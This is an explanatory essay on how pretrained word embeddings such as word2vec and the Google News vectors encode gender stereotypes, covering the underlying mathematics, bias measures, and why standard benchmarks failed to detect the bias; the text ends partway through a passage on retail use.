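# Word embeddings in use before their biases were known: how harms in language components escape detection

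## What word embeddings are and how software reuses them

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called its vector. A program builds the table from a large body of text, based only on which words occur near each other, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Embeddings have almost no use by themselves, so developers build them into search engines, CV parsers and other language software as components, which have no users of their own. Starting in 2013, Google, Stanford University and others put finished embeddings online for anyone to download. Researchers showed that these vectors carry gender and racial stereotypes only later, between 2015 and 2017.

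### Vectors and closeness

The numbers in a vector work as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room. A typical word embedding uses 300, which nobody can draw, but the same geometry applies. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

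In an invented two-dimensional example, "river" is at (3, 4), "lake" at (4, 3) and "tax" at (4, −3), so each vector has length 5. The dot product of "river" and "lake" is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a score of 0.96, so the two point in nearly the same direction. The dot product of "river" and "tax" is 12 − 12 = 0, so their score is also 0, which means the two are unrelated. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the score, so moving "river" to (6, 8) would leave every score unchanged.

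Ranking the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to one word gives that word's nearest neighbours without using a dictionary or atlas. On the project page for Google's *word2vec*, the program that made word embeddings popular, the list for "france" begins with "spain" at 0.68, "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes the rival GloVe vectors, gives a list for "frog" that begins with "frogs" and "toad" and soon includes "litoria" and "leptodactylidae", the scientific names of a genus and a family of frogs.

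Words can have similar vectors without having similar meanings. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, compared new GloVe vectors with human ratings of word similarity. For one of their embeddings, the ten largest mismatches were all pairs of opposites with high similarity scores, such as "agree" and "argue". Opposites appear in similar kinds of sentences, and cosine similarity reflects how similarly words are used, which can happen for many reasons besides shared meaning.

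### Analogy arithmetic and the words it leaves out

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives the step that leads from the one to the other. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that these steps are roughly equal for pairs of words in the same relation: the step from "apple" to "apples" is close to the step from "car" to "cars". A program can therefore answer a question of the form "a is to b as c is to x" by taking the step from a to b and starting it at c. It computes

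y = b − a + c

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. For "man is to woman as king is to x", the well-known answer is "queen".

The method also bars the program from returning a, b or c, a rule that popular accounts tend to omit. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's formula does not include it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), the first word2vec paper, states it in a parenthesis: "we discard the input question words during this search".

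A toy example shows how excluding an input word from the possible answers can change the result. Suppose "man" is at (1, −3), "woman" at (1, −2), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (3, 4). Then woman − man + king is (4, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to "queen" and 0.98 to "king". The sum is close to "king" because "man" and "woman" are close together, so adding the difference between them moves "king" only a short distance. The formula alone would therefore return "king", but with "king" excluded, the program returns "queen".

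Real embeddings behave the same way. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the standard set of analogy questions with every word allowed as an answer. The closest word was the third input word in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) tested Google's best-known published vectors and measured an accuracy of 0.74 when input words were excluded as answers and 0.21 when they were allowed.

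Even a correct answer is weaker evidence of a consistent step than it looks. Linzen also tried ignoring a and b and returning the nearest neighbour of c. This got 70% of the plural questions ("banana" to "bananas") right, because a plural usually lies next to its singular.

The rule does little harm for plurals and capital cities, since the right answer usually differs from the three words in the question. Singapore, which shares its name with its capital, is an exception. The rule does more harm with "man is to doctor as woman is to x", because the unprejudiced answer is arguably "doctor", which the standard code cannot return whatever the vectors are. Nissim and colleagues based their criticism of several famous examples of embedding bias on this point.

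### word2vec, GloVe and the Google News vectors

Researchers had shared word vectors before 2013. For *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) downloaded several earlier sets to compare with their own. word2vec made training possible on a larger scale, and an optimised version could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine. Tomas Mikolov and three colleagues at Google described the method in January 2013, and the project page dates from 30 July. Google announced word2vec publicly on 14 August in *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), which listed machine translation, question answering and conversational systems among the possible uses.

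Stanford released GloVe, short for Global Vectors, in August 2014. Its program counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole body of text, then fits the vectors to those counts. Stanford also offered ready-made vectors trained on several sources, including crawled web pages, Twitter, and a combination of Wikipedia and newswire.

The most important file in the history of embedding bias is Google's, usually known as the Google News vectors. It contains a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of Google News text. To find phrases, a program scored each pair of adjacent words by how often the two appeared together relative to how often each appeared at all. It joined high-scoring pairs into single entries, such as "computer_programmer".

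Documentation for the embeddings was thin. Readers of the word2vec papers could easily assume that Google had used one of the two training methods described there, when it had used the other. Mikolov named the correct method in a forum post, which the software documentation site Cultural Cartography reproduces. Carlson and colleagues write that nobody had carefully recorded the exact versions of the data behind Stanford's 2014 files or how the makers had cleaned it.

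### What an adopter receives

An adopter, meaning a firm or developer that builds someone else's component into a product, gets a table of numbers with 3 million rows and 300 columns from the Google News download. Each row is labeled with a word, but the columns have no labels, and none would fit, because properties such as gender correspond to combinations of columns. Moody explains this in a footnote to *A Word is Worth a Thousand Vectors*, an introduction for practitioners from the clothing retailer Stitch Fix. The footnote corrects the main text, where Moody tells readers that each column, or axis, encodes a property, so that a word further along the "gender axis" is more feminine.

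Word embeddings have no gender column to inspect or delete. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) had to reconstruct gender as a direction across all 300 columns, using the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". An adopter who scrolled through the file would see decimals, and would have to think of a calculation and run it to learn anything about the contents.

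Using the file took much less thought. In a tutorial, the programmer McCormick (2016) described it as a 1.5-gigabyte download that one line of code can load if the computer has enough memory. The legal terms were hardly an obstacle either. Google's project page carries the Apache licence, which permits commercial use, although the page also has a notice that the project is "released for research purposes only". Stanford released its vectors into the public domain.

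One set of downloaded word vectors could serve very different products because the help it gives is not specific to any task. Suppose a firm wants software to sort customer emails and has two thousand examples that staff have sorted. Several complaints among them contain the word "refund", but none contains "reimbursement". If the software treats words as index numbers, nothing connects the two, and it will handle a new email about reimbursement badly. If the two words have similar vectors, what the software learns about one carries over to the other. Search engines and CV parsers benefit in the same way, and none of the firms building these products needs its own 100 billion words of text.

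Mikolov and three co-authors predicted in January 2013 that word vectors would become an important building block for language software. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), by then at Facebook, wrote in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* that word vectors "have become basic building blocks" of many applications.

### Three kinds of embedding in products

A product can "use word embeddings" in three ways, which differ in who can examine the vectors.

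Pretrained vectors are trained once, and everyone who adopts them gets the same numbers. A stereotype that a researcher measures in the Google News vectors is therefore present in every product that loads the file unchanged, though it may not affect what the product does. Outsiders can at least study the vectors without the adopter's permission.

A firm can also run word2vec or GloVe on its own text. Moody recommends this for anyone with a highly specialised vocabulary and says it takes hundreds of millions of words. Stitch Fix's vectors included codes for individual garments, which no public file would contain. Such vectors pick up patterns from the firm's own documents and customers, and normally only the firm can test them.

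Many neural networks that process language begin with an embedding layer, a lookup table that converts each incoming word into a vector for the rest of the network to use. In the network that Mikolov and colleagues studied in *Linguistic Regularities*, training adjusted this table along with the rest of the network, only to predict the next word. In a translation system, training adjusts the table to produce good translations. Because the table forms inside the larger model and doesn't have to exist as a separate file, people outside the company that built it usually see only the output. A sexist translation therefore doesn't prove that the translator contains Google's published vectors, and measurements of those vectors can't be treated as measurements of the translator.

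Developers can replace the word vectors that come with a toolkit. To test their new vectors, Carlson and colleagues substituted them for the default ones in the name-recognition part of Stanza, Stanford's language toolkit, and kept them fixed while the rest of the system trained. Developers may also let training change downloaded vectors, and then the numbers in the product no longer match the public file.

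### From word tables to text embedding models

A word table holds one vector per word, regardless of context. Nissim and colleagues point out that "read" has the same vector in the present tense as in the past. The table has no vectors for sentences, so early users averaged the vectors of the words. In an example on Google's project page, the entry nearest to the average of "Chinese" and "river" is "Yangtze_River", with a similarity score of 0.67. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

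A text embedding model converts a whole sentence or document, such as a résumé, into one vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The models in use in 2025 and 2026 are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. In a transformer, the numbers for each word depend on the words around it, so "bank" affects the vector differently in a sentence about mortgages than in one about fishing. Developers often get these vectors by sending text over the internet to a model on another company's server.

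Developers use text embedding models in much the same way as they used older word vectors. Another organisation has usually trained the model, the individual numbers in a vector still have no readable meaning, and developers still usually compare two texts by cosine similarity. To rank documents against a query, software turns the query and each document into vectors and sorts the documents by their similarity scores. The code for that last step can be identical in a 2015 product that averaged word2vec vectors and a 2026 product that calls a text embedding model.

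Word tables are still in use. Stanford released new GloVe vectors in July 2025, and Carlson and colleagues argue that such tables remain valuable where data or computing power is scarce, or where researchers want a model they can interpret. They report tests of the new vectors on vocabulary, analogies, word similarity and the recognition of names, but none for stereotypes.

Such a test is harder to run exhaustively on the newer models. A word table is finite, so a tester can score all 3 million entries of the Google News vectors against any pair of words. A text embedding model accepts any text, so the tester has to choose which sentences or résumés to feed in, and the result applies only to those.

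## How stereotypes in text become distances between vectors

A training program sets the position of "nurse" relative to "she" and "he" in a word embedding entirely by repeating one task billions of times. The task is to distinguish words that occurred near each other in the text from words that did not.

### Training on neighbouring words

Skip-gram, one of word2vec's two training methods, moves a window along the text and pairs the word in the middle with each of its neighbours. In "the nurse said she was tired", a window of two words to each side pairs "nurse" with "the", "said" and "she". The window then moves one word and pairs "said" with "the", "nurse", "she" and "was". During training, every word has a word vector, used when the word is in the middle, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour. Developers normally keep only the word vectors.

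As Mikolov and colleagues set it out, the goal is to make the actual neighbours as probable as possible given the word in the middle. For a text of T words and a window of m words to each side, training maximises

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

where j runs from −m to m and skips 0. Computing p exactly would mean comparing each neighbour with the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Negative sampling replaces that with an easier task. For every real pair, the program draws k words at random and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. With w as the word vector, c as the context vector of the real neighbour and n₁ to nₖ as those of the random words, it maximises

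log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a dot product into the probability that a pair is real. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words work well for small texts and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

Training adjusts the two vectors in each pair slightly. It raises their dot product if the pair comes from the text, like "nurse" and "she", and lowers it if the pair comes from the random draw, like "nurse" and "gravel". "Nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "she", "ward" and "patient", so training moves both towards the same context vectors. Eventually they point in similar directions, even if the two words never appear near each other.

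### From counts to association scores

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this objective. Take a single pair, such as "nurse" and "she". The text contains #(w, c) real examples of it. The random draws add about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| false ones, where #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word and |D| is the number of pairs in the whole text. A real example looks exactly like a false one, so the program can do no better than get the odds right, and the right odds are the number of real examples divided by the number of false ones. In the formula for σ, the odds equal e raised to the power of the dot product. Taking logarithms gives

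w · c = log( #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first term is a much older statistic called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. PMI is 0 when the two frequencies are equal and positive when the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

To see how text becomes a score, suppose a text yields 10 million pairs, each made of a middle word and a neighbour. "She" is the neighbour in 100,000 pairs and "he" in 200,000. "Nurse" is the middle word in 2,000 pairs and "engineer" in 4,000.

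| Pair | Count | Count expected by chance | PMI | Dot product if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 80 | 20 | log 4 = 1.39 | −0.22 |
| nurse, he | 40 | 40 | log 1 = 0 | −1.61 |
| engineer, she | 20 | 40 | log 0.5 = −0.69 | −2.30 |
| engineer, he | 120 | 80 | log 1.5 = 0.41 | −1.20 |

"Nurse" occurs near "she" twice as often as near "he", even though "he" is more common in this text, so its association with "she" is stronger than the raw counts suggest. The difference between the two PMI values is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, which makes "nurse" four times as likely to occur near a given "she" as near a given "he". For "engineer" the difference is −1.10, so it is three times as likely to occur near a given "he" as near a given "she". The term log k is the same in every row and cancels out of both differences.

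The invented figure for "nurse" is close to one measured on English Wikipedia. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, made the same calculation with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male ones. They found that "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to occur near the female words.

Levy and Goldberg's equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every score independently, and real vectors have too few. When Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and k = 5, the objective ended 36% away from its best possible value at 500 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. Training can't fit every score exactly, and it gives frequent pairs more weight than rare ones.

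According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), models of this type compress a table of co-occurrence scores, nearly the same as the PMI table, by keeping its strongest patterns. Each extra dimension adds a finer pattern, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains. Gender affects the neighbours of thousands of words, so it is probably among the broad patterns that survive.

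### Why "male nurse" doesn't make "nurse" a male word

Word vectors are learned from co-occurrence, but counting phrases can give the wrong idea of a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". By that count, nursing would be a more masculine occupation than playing quarterback, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

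The usual explanation for the misleading counts is reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times in about a trillion words of web text. They argue that people leave out what their readers already know, so they mention a pencil's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow. On this account, writers add "male" to "nurse" because readers would otherwise picture a woman.

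The surprise account fits less well across many occupations. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) compares how often "male", "female" and similar adjectives modify 37 occupation nouns on Reddit and Wikipedia with US labour statistics. If writers mention gender because it is surprising, they should mention it more in occupations that either gender dominates. Gender mentions correlated only very weakly with this dominance (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, mentions of gender, whether male or female, rose with the share of women in the occupation (a correlation of 0.49). Surprise could still explain "male nurse", but a more general habit of treating women's occupations as gendered may explain it too.

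Most sentences about nurses contain "she" and "her", along with the vocabulary of nursing, which has associations of its own. Two words have a first-order association when they occur near each other, and a second-order association when they share neighbours. Cosine similarity between word vectors reflects the second kind. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) lists the shared context words that contribute most to the gender score of "nurse". They include "midwife", "matron" and "nursing" on the female side, and "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant" on the male side. "Midwife" therefore helps to bring "nurse" closer to "she", even though it is not a female word by definition.

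*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that analogies persist even after researchers remove all the word pairs of a relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the training text. Deleting every sentence that puts "she" next to "nurse" would therefore probably not make the vector for "nurse" neutral.

Counting fails in the "male nurse" case mainly because of what is counted. Counts over a wider window, adjusted for how common each word is, do well. Valentini and colleagues compared gender scores for occupations with the share of women who hold them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which makes this adjustment, reached a correlation of 0.69, against 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. Rekabsaz and colleagues generally got better results from first-order associations, reconstructed from the trained vectors, than from the usual cosine similarity. With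 skip-gram vectors, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66 on a list of 40 occupations and from 0.59 to 0.67 on a list of 96. With GloVe, however, cosine similarity did slightly better on the shorter list.

This is a good reason for someone studying the text to prefer counts. But an adopter's software compares vectors, so it picks up associations through "midwife" and "matron" whether or not those associations accurately measure anything.

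### The gender direction, direct bias and indirect bias

To score how gendered a vector is, a tester needs a gender direction, the line in the vector space that runs from "he" to "she". Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough version. Because individual words can have other uses, as "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "her" and "his", and "Mary" and "John". They found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. They call this direction g and give it length 1.

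Direct bias is an association between a word that should be neutral and the gender direction. For a set N of such words, Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over all words w in N, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its cosine similarity with g. At c = 0, any overlap counts in full, which might suit a setting where even a slight preference between candidates is unacceptable.

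For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, direct bias at c = 1 was 0.08. Random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans slightly towards one gender. The average hides strongly gendered words such as "nurse", and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show which way any word leans.

Indirect bias is a link between two gender-neutral words that exists because both are associated with the same gender. To look for it, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew a line from "football" to "softball" and ranked occupations along it. The five at the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Softball teams have pitchers, but receptionists have no obvious connection with the sport.

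The test for whether gender explains such a link is to take gender out and see how much similarity is left. Write w⊥ for what remains of a vector w after subtracting its component along g. For two word vectors w and v of length 1, the share of their similarity that comes from gender is

β(w, v) = ( w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥) ) / (w · v)

β is the share of the similarity between two words that gender explains. If two words have a similarity of 0.30 with gender included and 0.10 without it, β is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. Those similarities are invented, but 67% is the actual figure for "receptionist" and "softball". When paired with "softball", "waitress" has a β of 35%, "registered nurse" 29% and "pitcher" −1%, so gender explains none of the link between "pitcher" and "softball".

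This percentage doesn't show how similar the two words were to begin with, and it counts everything along g as gender. It does help separate links that may reflect bias from those that don't. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be similar even if they didn't. Indirect bias is also easier to miss than direct bias. A tester who compared "receptionist" with "she" and "he" would find the direct association but wouldn't learn that the word had also moved closer to "softball".

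### Copying or amplifying

The vectors might simply summarize sexist text accurately, or training might add to or reduce its bias. Finding out requires scoring the text and the vectors on the same scale. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) scored each word's vector by its dot product with a gender direction of length 1, without dividing by the vector's length. Because dot products are linked to PMI, the researchers could also calculate from the counts alone what the score would be if the vectors reproduced the text perfectly. The difference between the two scores is what training adds or removes.

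Researchers trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared three groups of words: 164 gendered by definition, such as "queen"; 68 gendered by stereotype; and 200 others drawn at random from words that occur at least 10,000 times. In the table, a negative score for a single word means it leans female, and a positive score means it leans male. The group averages use absolute values.

| Word or group | Score expected from the text | Score in the vectors |
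|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| Average, random neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Average, stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Average, words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |

Words in the random group, which most of a vocabulary resembles, were no more gendered in the embedding than in the text. Stereotyped words and words with a gender in their definition became considerably more gendered on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to second-order association. When an embedding has too few dimensions to reproduce every score, words that share many neighbours can end up closer together than their direct co-occurrence would justify. "Nurse" shares neighbours with many female-leaning words, unlike "speed" or "calf".

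The amplification is uneven. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the text and became more neutral in the embedding, while "architect" went from slightly female to slightly male. The average may also be too high. Ethayarajh and colleagues took their stereotyped words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from the Google News vectors. Those words made the list because an embedding had already given them stereotyped positions, so a list of occupations chosen without looking at any vectors might show a smaller gap. The score expected from the text also depends on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. The finding that training doesn't amplify most words' gender associations avoids the selection problem, since it came from a random sample of words.

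### Tracing the bias to particular articles

Some texts contribute far more to a measured bias than others. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, published between 1987 and 2007, contributed to a bias. They trained GloVe vectors on the articles and scored them with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which here compared how close science words and arts words lie to male and female words. The vectors scored 1.14, where 0 would mean no difference and a positive score means that science words are more strongly associated with male words than arts words are.

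Brunet and colleagues estimated how deleting a single article would change the test score without retraining GloVe. Retraining without each article in turn would take 1.4 million runs, and scores vary slightly between runs on identical text, which would hide the effect of one article. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of smaller tables for the individual articles. Subtracting one article's counts changes the error that GloVe minimises, and a statistical technique called influence functions estimates how far each vector would move as a result. The researchers needed this estimate only for the 32 words in the test, and they simplified the calculation by letting the word vectors move while holding GloVe's other parameters fixed.

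To check the estimates, they removed whole groups of articles, retrained the embeddings five times for each group and compared the new scores with the predicted ones. They repeated this on the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia and with a harmless association, which links musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. In all four combinations of corpus and association, the predictions explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the real scores. Removing a group that the method had picked out as influential changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random groups.

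Removing the 1,000 *New York Times* articles (0.07% of the total) with the largest predicted contribution reversed the score. Many of the articles that raised it are unsurprising, including obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that lowered it most. Other articles had odd effects, such as a guide to events on Long Island that raised the score even though it mentions an astronomy evening hosted by a group called Woman in Science.

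Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for the test words would have missed them. Simple counting also worked poorly. On Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles selected by a PMI-based method lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten selected by Brunet and colleagues' method lowered it by 40%.

WEAT averages over a few words, and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest in their respective sets. A rare word's vector depends on relatively few sentences, so a handful of articles can change both the vector and the average. A large share of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", so the result doesn't show that 0.07% of the newspaper contains the stereotype. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate the score by choosing a few documents well.

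### Why nothing fails visibly

The training objective has no term that separates a stereotype from a fact. "Paris" occurs near "France" more often than chance, as do "queen" and "nurse" near "she", and training treats all three as co-occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues stressed that their model had organised countries and capitals without being given any information about what a capital city is. The model was also given no information that a nurse can be a man. If training had placed "nurse" at equal distances from "she" and "he", the vector would have predicted the words around "nurse" less accurately, and prediction error is the only error that training measures.

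Whether a word's vector is closer to "she" or to "he" doesn't show whether the word is gendered by definition or by stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words of both kinds, such as "waitress" for definition and "sewing" for stereotype. They then guessed each word's gender from which of the two pronouns its vector was closer to. The guess was right for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of those gendered by stereotype.

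The bias does not have to affect accuracy, either. Brunet and colleagues also trained word2vec vectors on the *New York Times*, which had a bias score of 1.35. They then removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the collection, and retrained word2vec. The score fell to 0.11, but accuracy on analogy questions did not change significantly, so a developer who relied on that accuracy could not have distinguished the two embeddings.

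## How the vectors were tested and adopted without the bias showing

In the years after 2013, the makers of word vectors tested them mainly on word pairs that people had rated for similarity and on analogy questions. Both are component tests, which measure the vectors themselves. They are quick to run, and each produces a single score, so embeddings are easy to compare.

Google explained on the word2vec project page that the quality of the vectors "is crucial for any application", but that trying many settings on a complex task takes too long, so it supplied simple test sets instead. In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues wrote that they expected vectors with higher analogy accuracy to be more useful for certain applications, but they did not test this.

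### Word-similarity lists

One of the older lists still in use is *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, which Finkelstein and colleagues introduced in 2001. It has 353 pairs of words in two sets, one scored by 13 people and the other by 16, all with near-native English. They rated how related the words in each pair were, from 0 for totally unrelated to 10 for very closely related. To test an embedding, a developer ranks the pairs once by average human score and once by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The embedding's score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

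The human scores are the correct answers, so if the raters rate two words as related because of a stereotype, an embedding that places those words close together gets a better result.

A stereotype could also lower the result, at least in principle. SimLex-999, a later list of 999 pairs, includes "woman" and "secretary", to which raters gave an average similarity of only 1.98 out of 10. An embedding that put the two words close together would lose marks, but very few. When no two pairs tie, the rank correlation is

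ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. If an embedding ranked "woman" and "secretary" 500 places too high, that pair would cost it 6 × 250,000 / (999 × 998,000), or 0.0015. Ordinary differences between embeddings are far larger. When Carlson and colleagues ran SimLex-999 on Stanford's old and new 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, the results were 0.371 and 0.338. And a high similarity for "woman" and "secretary" would mean little without the matching figure for "man" and "secretary".

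### The Google analogy set

Mikolov and colleagues thought similarity was too easy to demonstrate. Earlier papers, they wrote, typically printed a table of words with their nearest neighbours and left readers to judge it by intuition. They built a set of 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, with 8,869 about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. For each category they listed word pairs by hand, then combined the pairs into questions. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the expected word, so synonyms were marked wrong.

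The test set came with the word2vec code and became the standard. Church (2016) ran it on the Google News vectors in *Word2Vec*, a column for a language-engineering journal. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 categories.

| Category | Questions | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 1,332 | young, younger; wide, wider | 91% |
| Nationalities | 1,599 | Ukraine, Ukrainian; Switzerland, Swiss | 90% |
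| Family | 506 | uncle, aunt; stepson, stepdaughter | 85% |
| World capitals | 4,695 | Zagreb, Croatia; Dublin, Ireland | 79% |
| US cities and states | 2,467 | Worcester, Massachusetts; Cincinnati, Ohio | 71% |
| Currencies | 866 | Vietnam, dong; USA, dollar | 35% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 992 | usual, usually; unfortunate, unfortunately | 29% |

The family category is the only one about gender. Its 506 questions come from combining each of 23 word pairs with the other 22. Mikolov and colleagues, Linzen, and Church all give examples from it, such as "brother" and "sister" or "groom" and "bride", and all of their examples are gendered by definition.

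The question "brother is to sister as grandson is to x" has only one correct answer, "granddaughter". In an invented embedding with three coordinates, for gender, family and work, "brother" is at (−1, 2, 0), "sister" at (1, 2, 0), "grandson" at (−1, 3, 0) and "granddaughter" at (1, 3, 0). Sister − brother + grandson is (1, 3, 0), the position of "granddaughter", so the embedding's answer is marked correct.

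If the vocabulary also includes "nurse" at (0, 0, 3), the word has no gender component and its cosine similarity to the sum is 0. Moving it to the female side, at (1, 0, 3), raises the similarity to 0.1. The embedding gets the same mark either way, because "granddaughter" stays at 1. It would lose the mark only if an occupation were closer to the sum than "granddaughter".

An embedding does well on the family questions if the step from a male word to its female counterpart is much the same for every pair. Such an embedding has a consistent gender direction, and Mikolov and colleagues deliberately looked for designs that preserved such regularities. Stereotypes depend on the same direction. For example, "nurse" and "architect" lie on opposite sides along it. It is unknown whether pursuing higher scores made stereotypes stronger, since none of these tests measured them.

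Adding a question about occupations would not have solved the problem. The standard code never returns a word that appears in the question, so it can't answer "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "doctor". The format only works for relations in which the answer must differ from the input.

Gender also had little effect on overall accuracy. The family questions make up 2.6% of the set, while the two categories of capital cities make up 26%. Linzen warned that overall accuracy is potentially misleading because capitals affect it far more than gender does.

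Church had broader doubts about the question set. It uses only 905 different words, and each appears in at least two positions in the questions. The third word of a question determines the answer in 85% of cases and narrows it to one or two words in 99.6%. Church used these patterns to write a program that "cheated" and scored 98.7%. On 190 questions adapted from the SAT, the American college admission test, the Google News vectors got only 1% right. Even apart from bias, high scores on the standard set were therefore weak evidence that the vectors could solve analogies in general.

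### Two embeddings with the same scores

Bolukbasi and colleagues provided the most direct evidence that these tests could not detect stereotypes. They removed the gender component from the Google News vectors of words that should be neutral, then ran standard tests on both the original and changed versions, using a reduced vocabulary. The score fell from 54.5 to 54.1 on WordSim-353, rose from 62.3 to 62.4 on a similarity list from 1965, and stayed at 57.0 on a set of grammatical analogies.

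Crowd workers judged the 150 best "she–he" analogies from each of the same two embeddings. A majority considered 19% of them stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues presented the stable benchmark scores as good news because they meant the vectors had kept their useful properties.

Developers also looked at individual outputs, and some errors were obvious. In a table of relations published by Mikolov and colleagues, the pair "Japan" and "sushi" produced "tapas" for France. Another row used the pair "Einstein" and "scientist" and produced "midfielder" for Messi, "violinist" for Mozart and "painter" for Picasso. All four are men, so that row could not have shown that the vectors treat women's occupations differently.

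### Search, question retrieval and retail

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that hundreds or thousands of papers had covered word embeddings and their applications, "from Web search to parsing Curriculum Vitae", and that none had recognised how sexist the vectors were. There is much less evidence that actual products used embeddings in those years than one might expect from the number of papers.

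For search, they cite work by Nalisnick and three co-authors from April 2016 on ranking documents with word embeddings. They say cautiously that word vectors, when carefully combined with existing methods, "have the potential to improve" the relevance of web pages. For question retrieval (finding earlier questions that match a new one), they cite a 2016 paper by Lei, Joshi and colleagues. These research papers are evidence that people were trying embeddings for these purposes, but not that a particular search engine or help forum used the Google News vectors.

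In March 2015, Moody described how Stitch Fix, a retailer that picks out clothes for its customers, used word vectors to interpret customers' notes. A customer who mentions a "third trimester" should see maternity clothes, and one who "used to wear scrubs to work" probably has a medical job. Software can score how closely a note matches a topic by cosine similarity. The note "I need some weekend wear. Comfy but stylish" had a similarity of 0.308 to "casual" and 0.096 to "broken".

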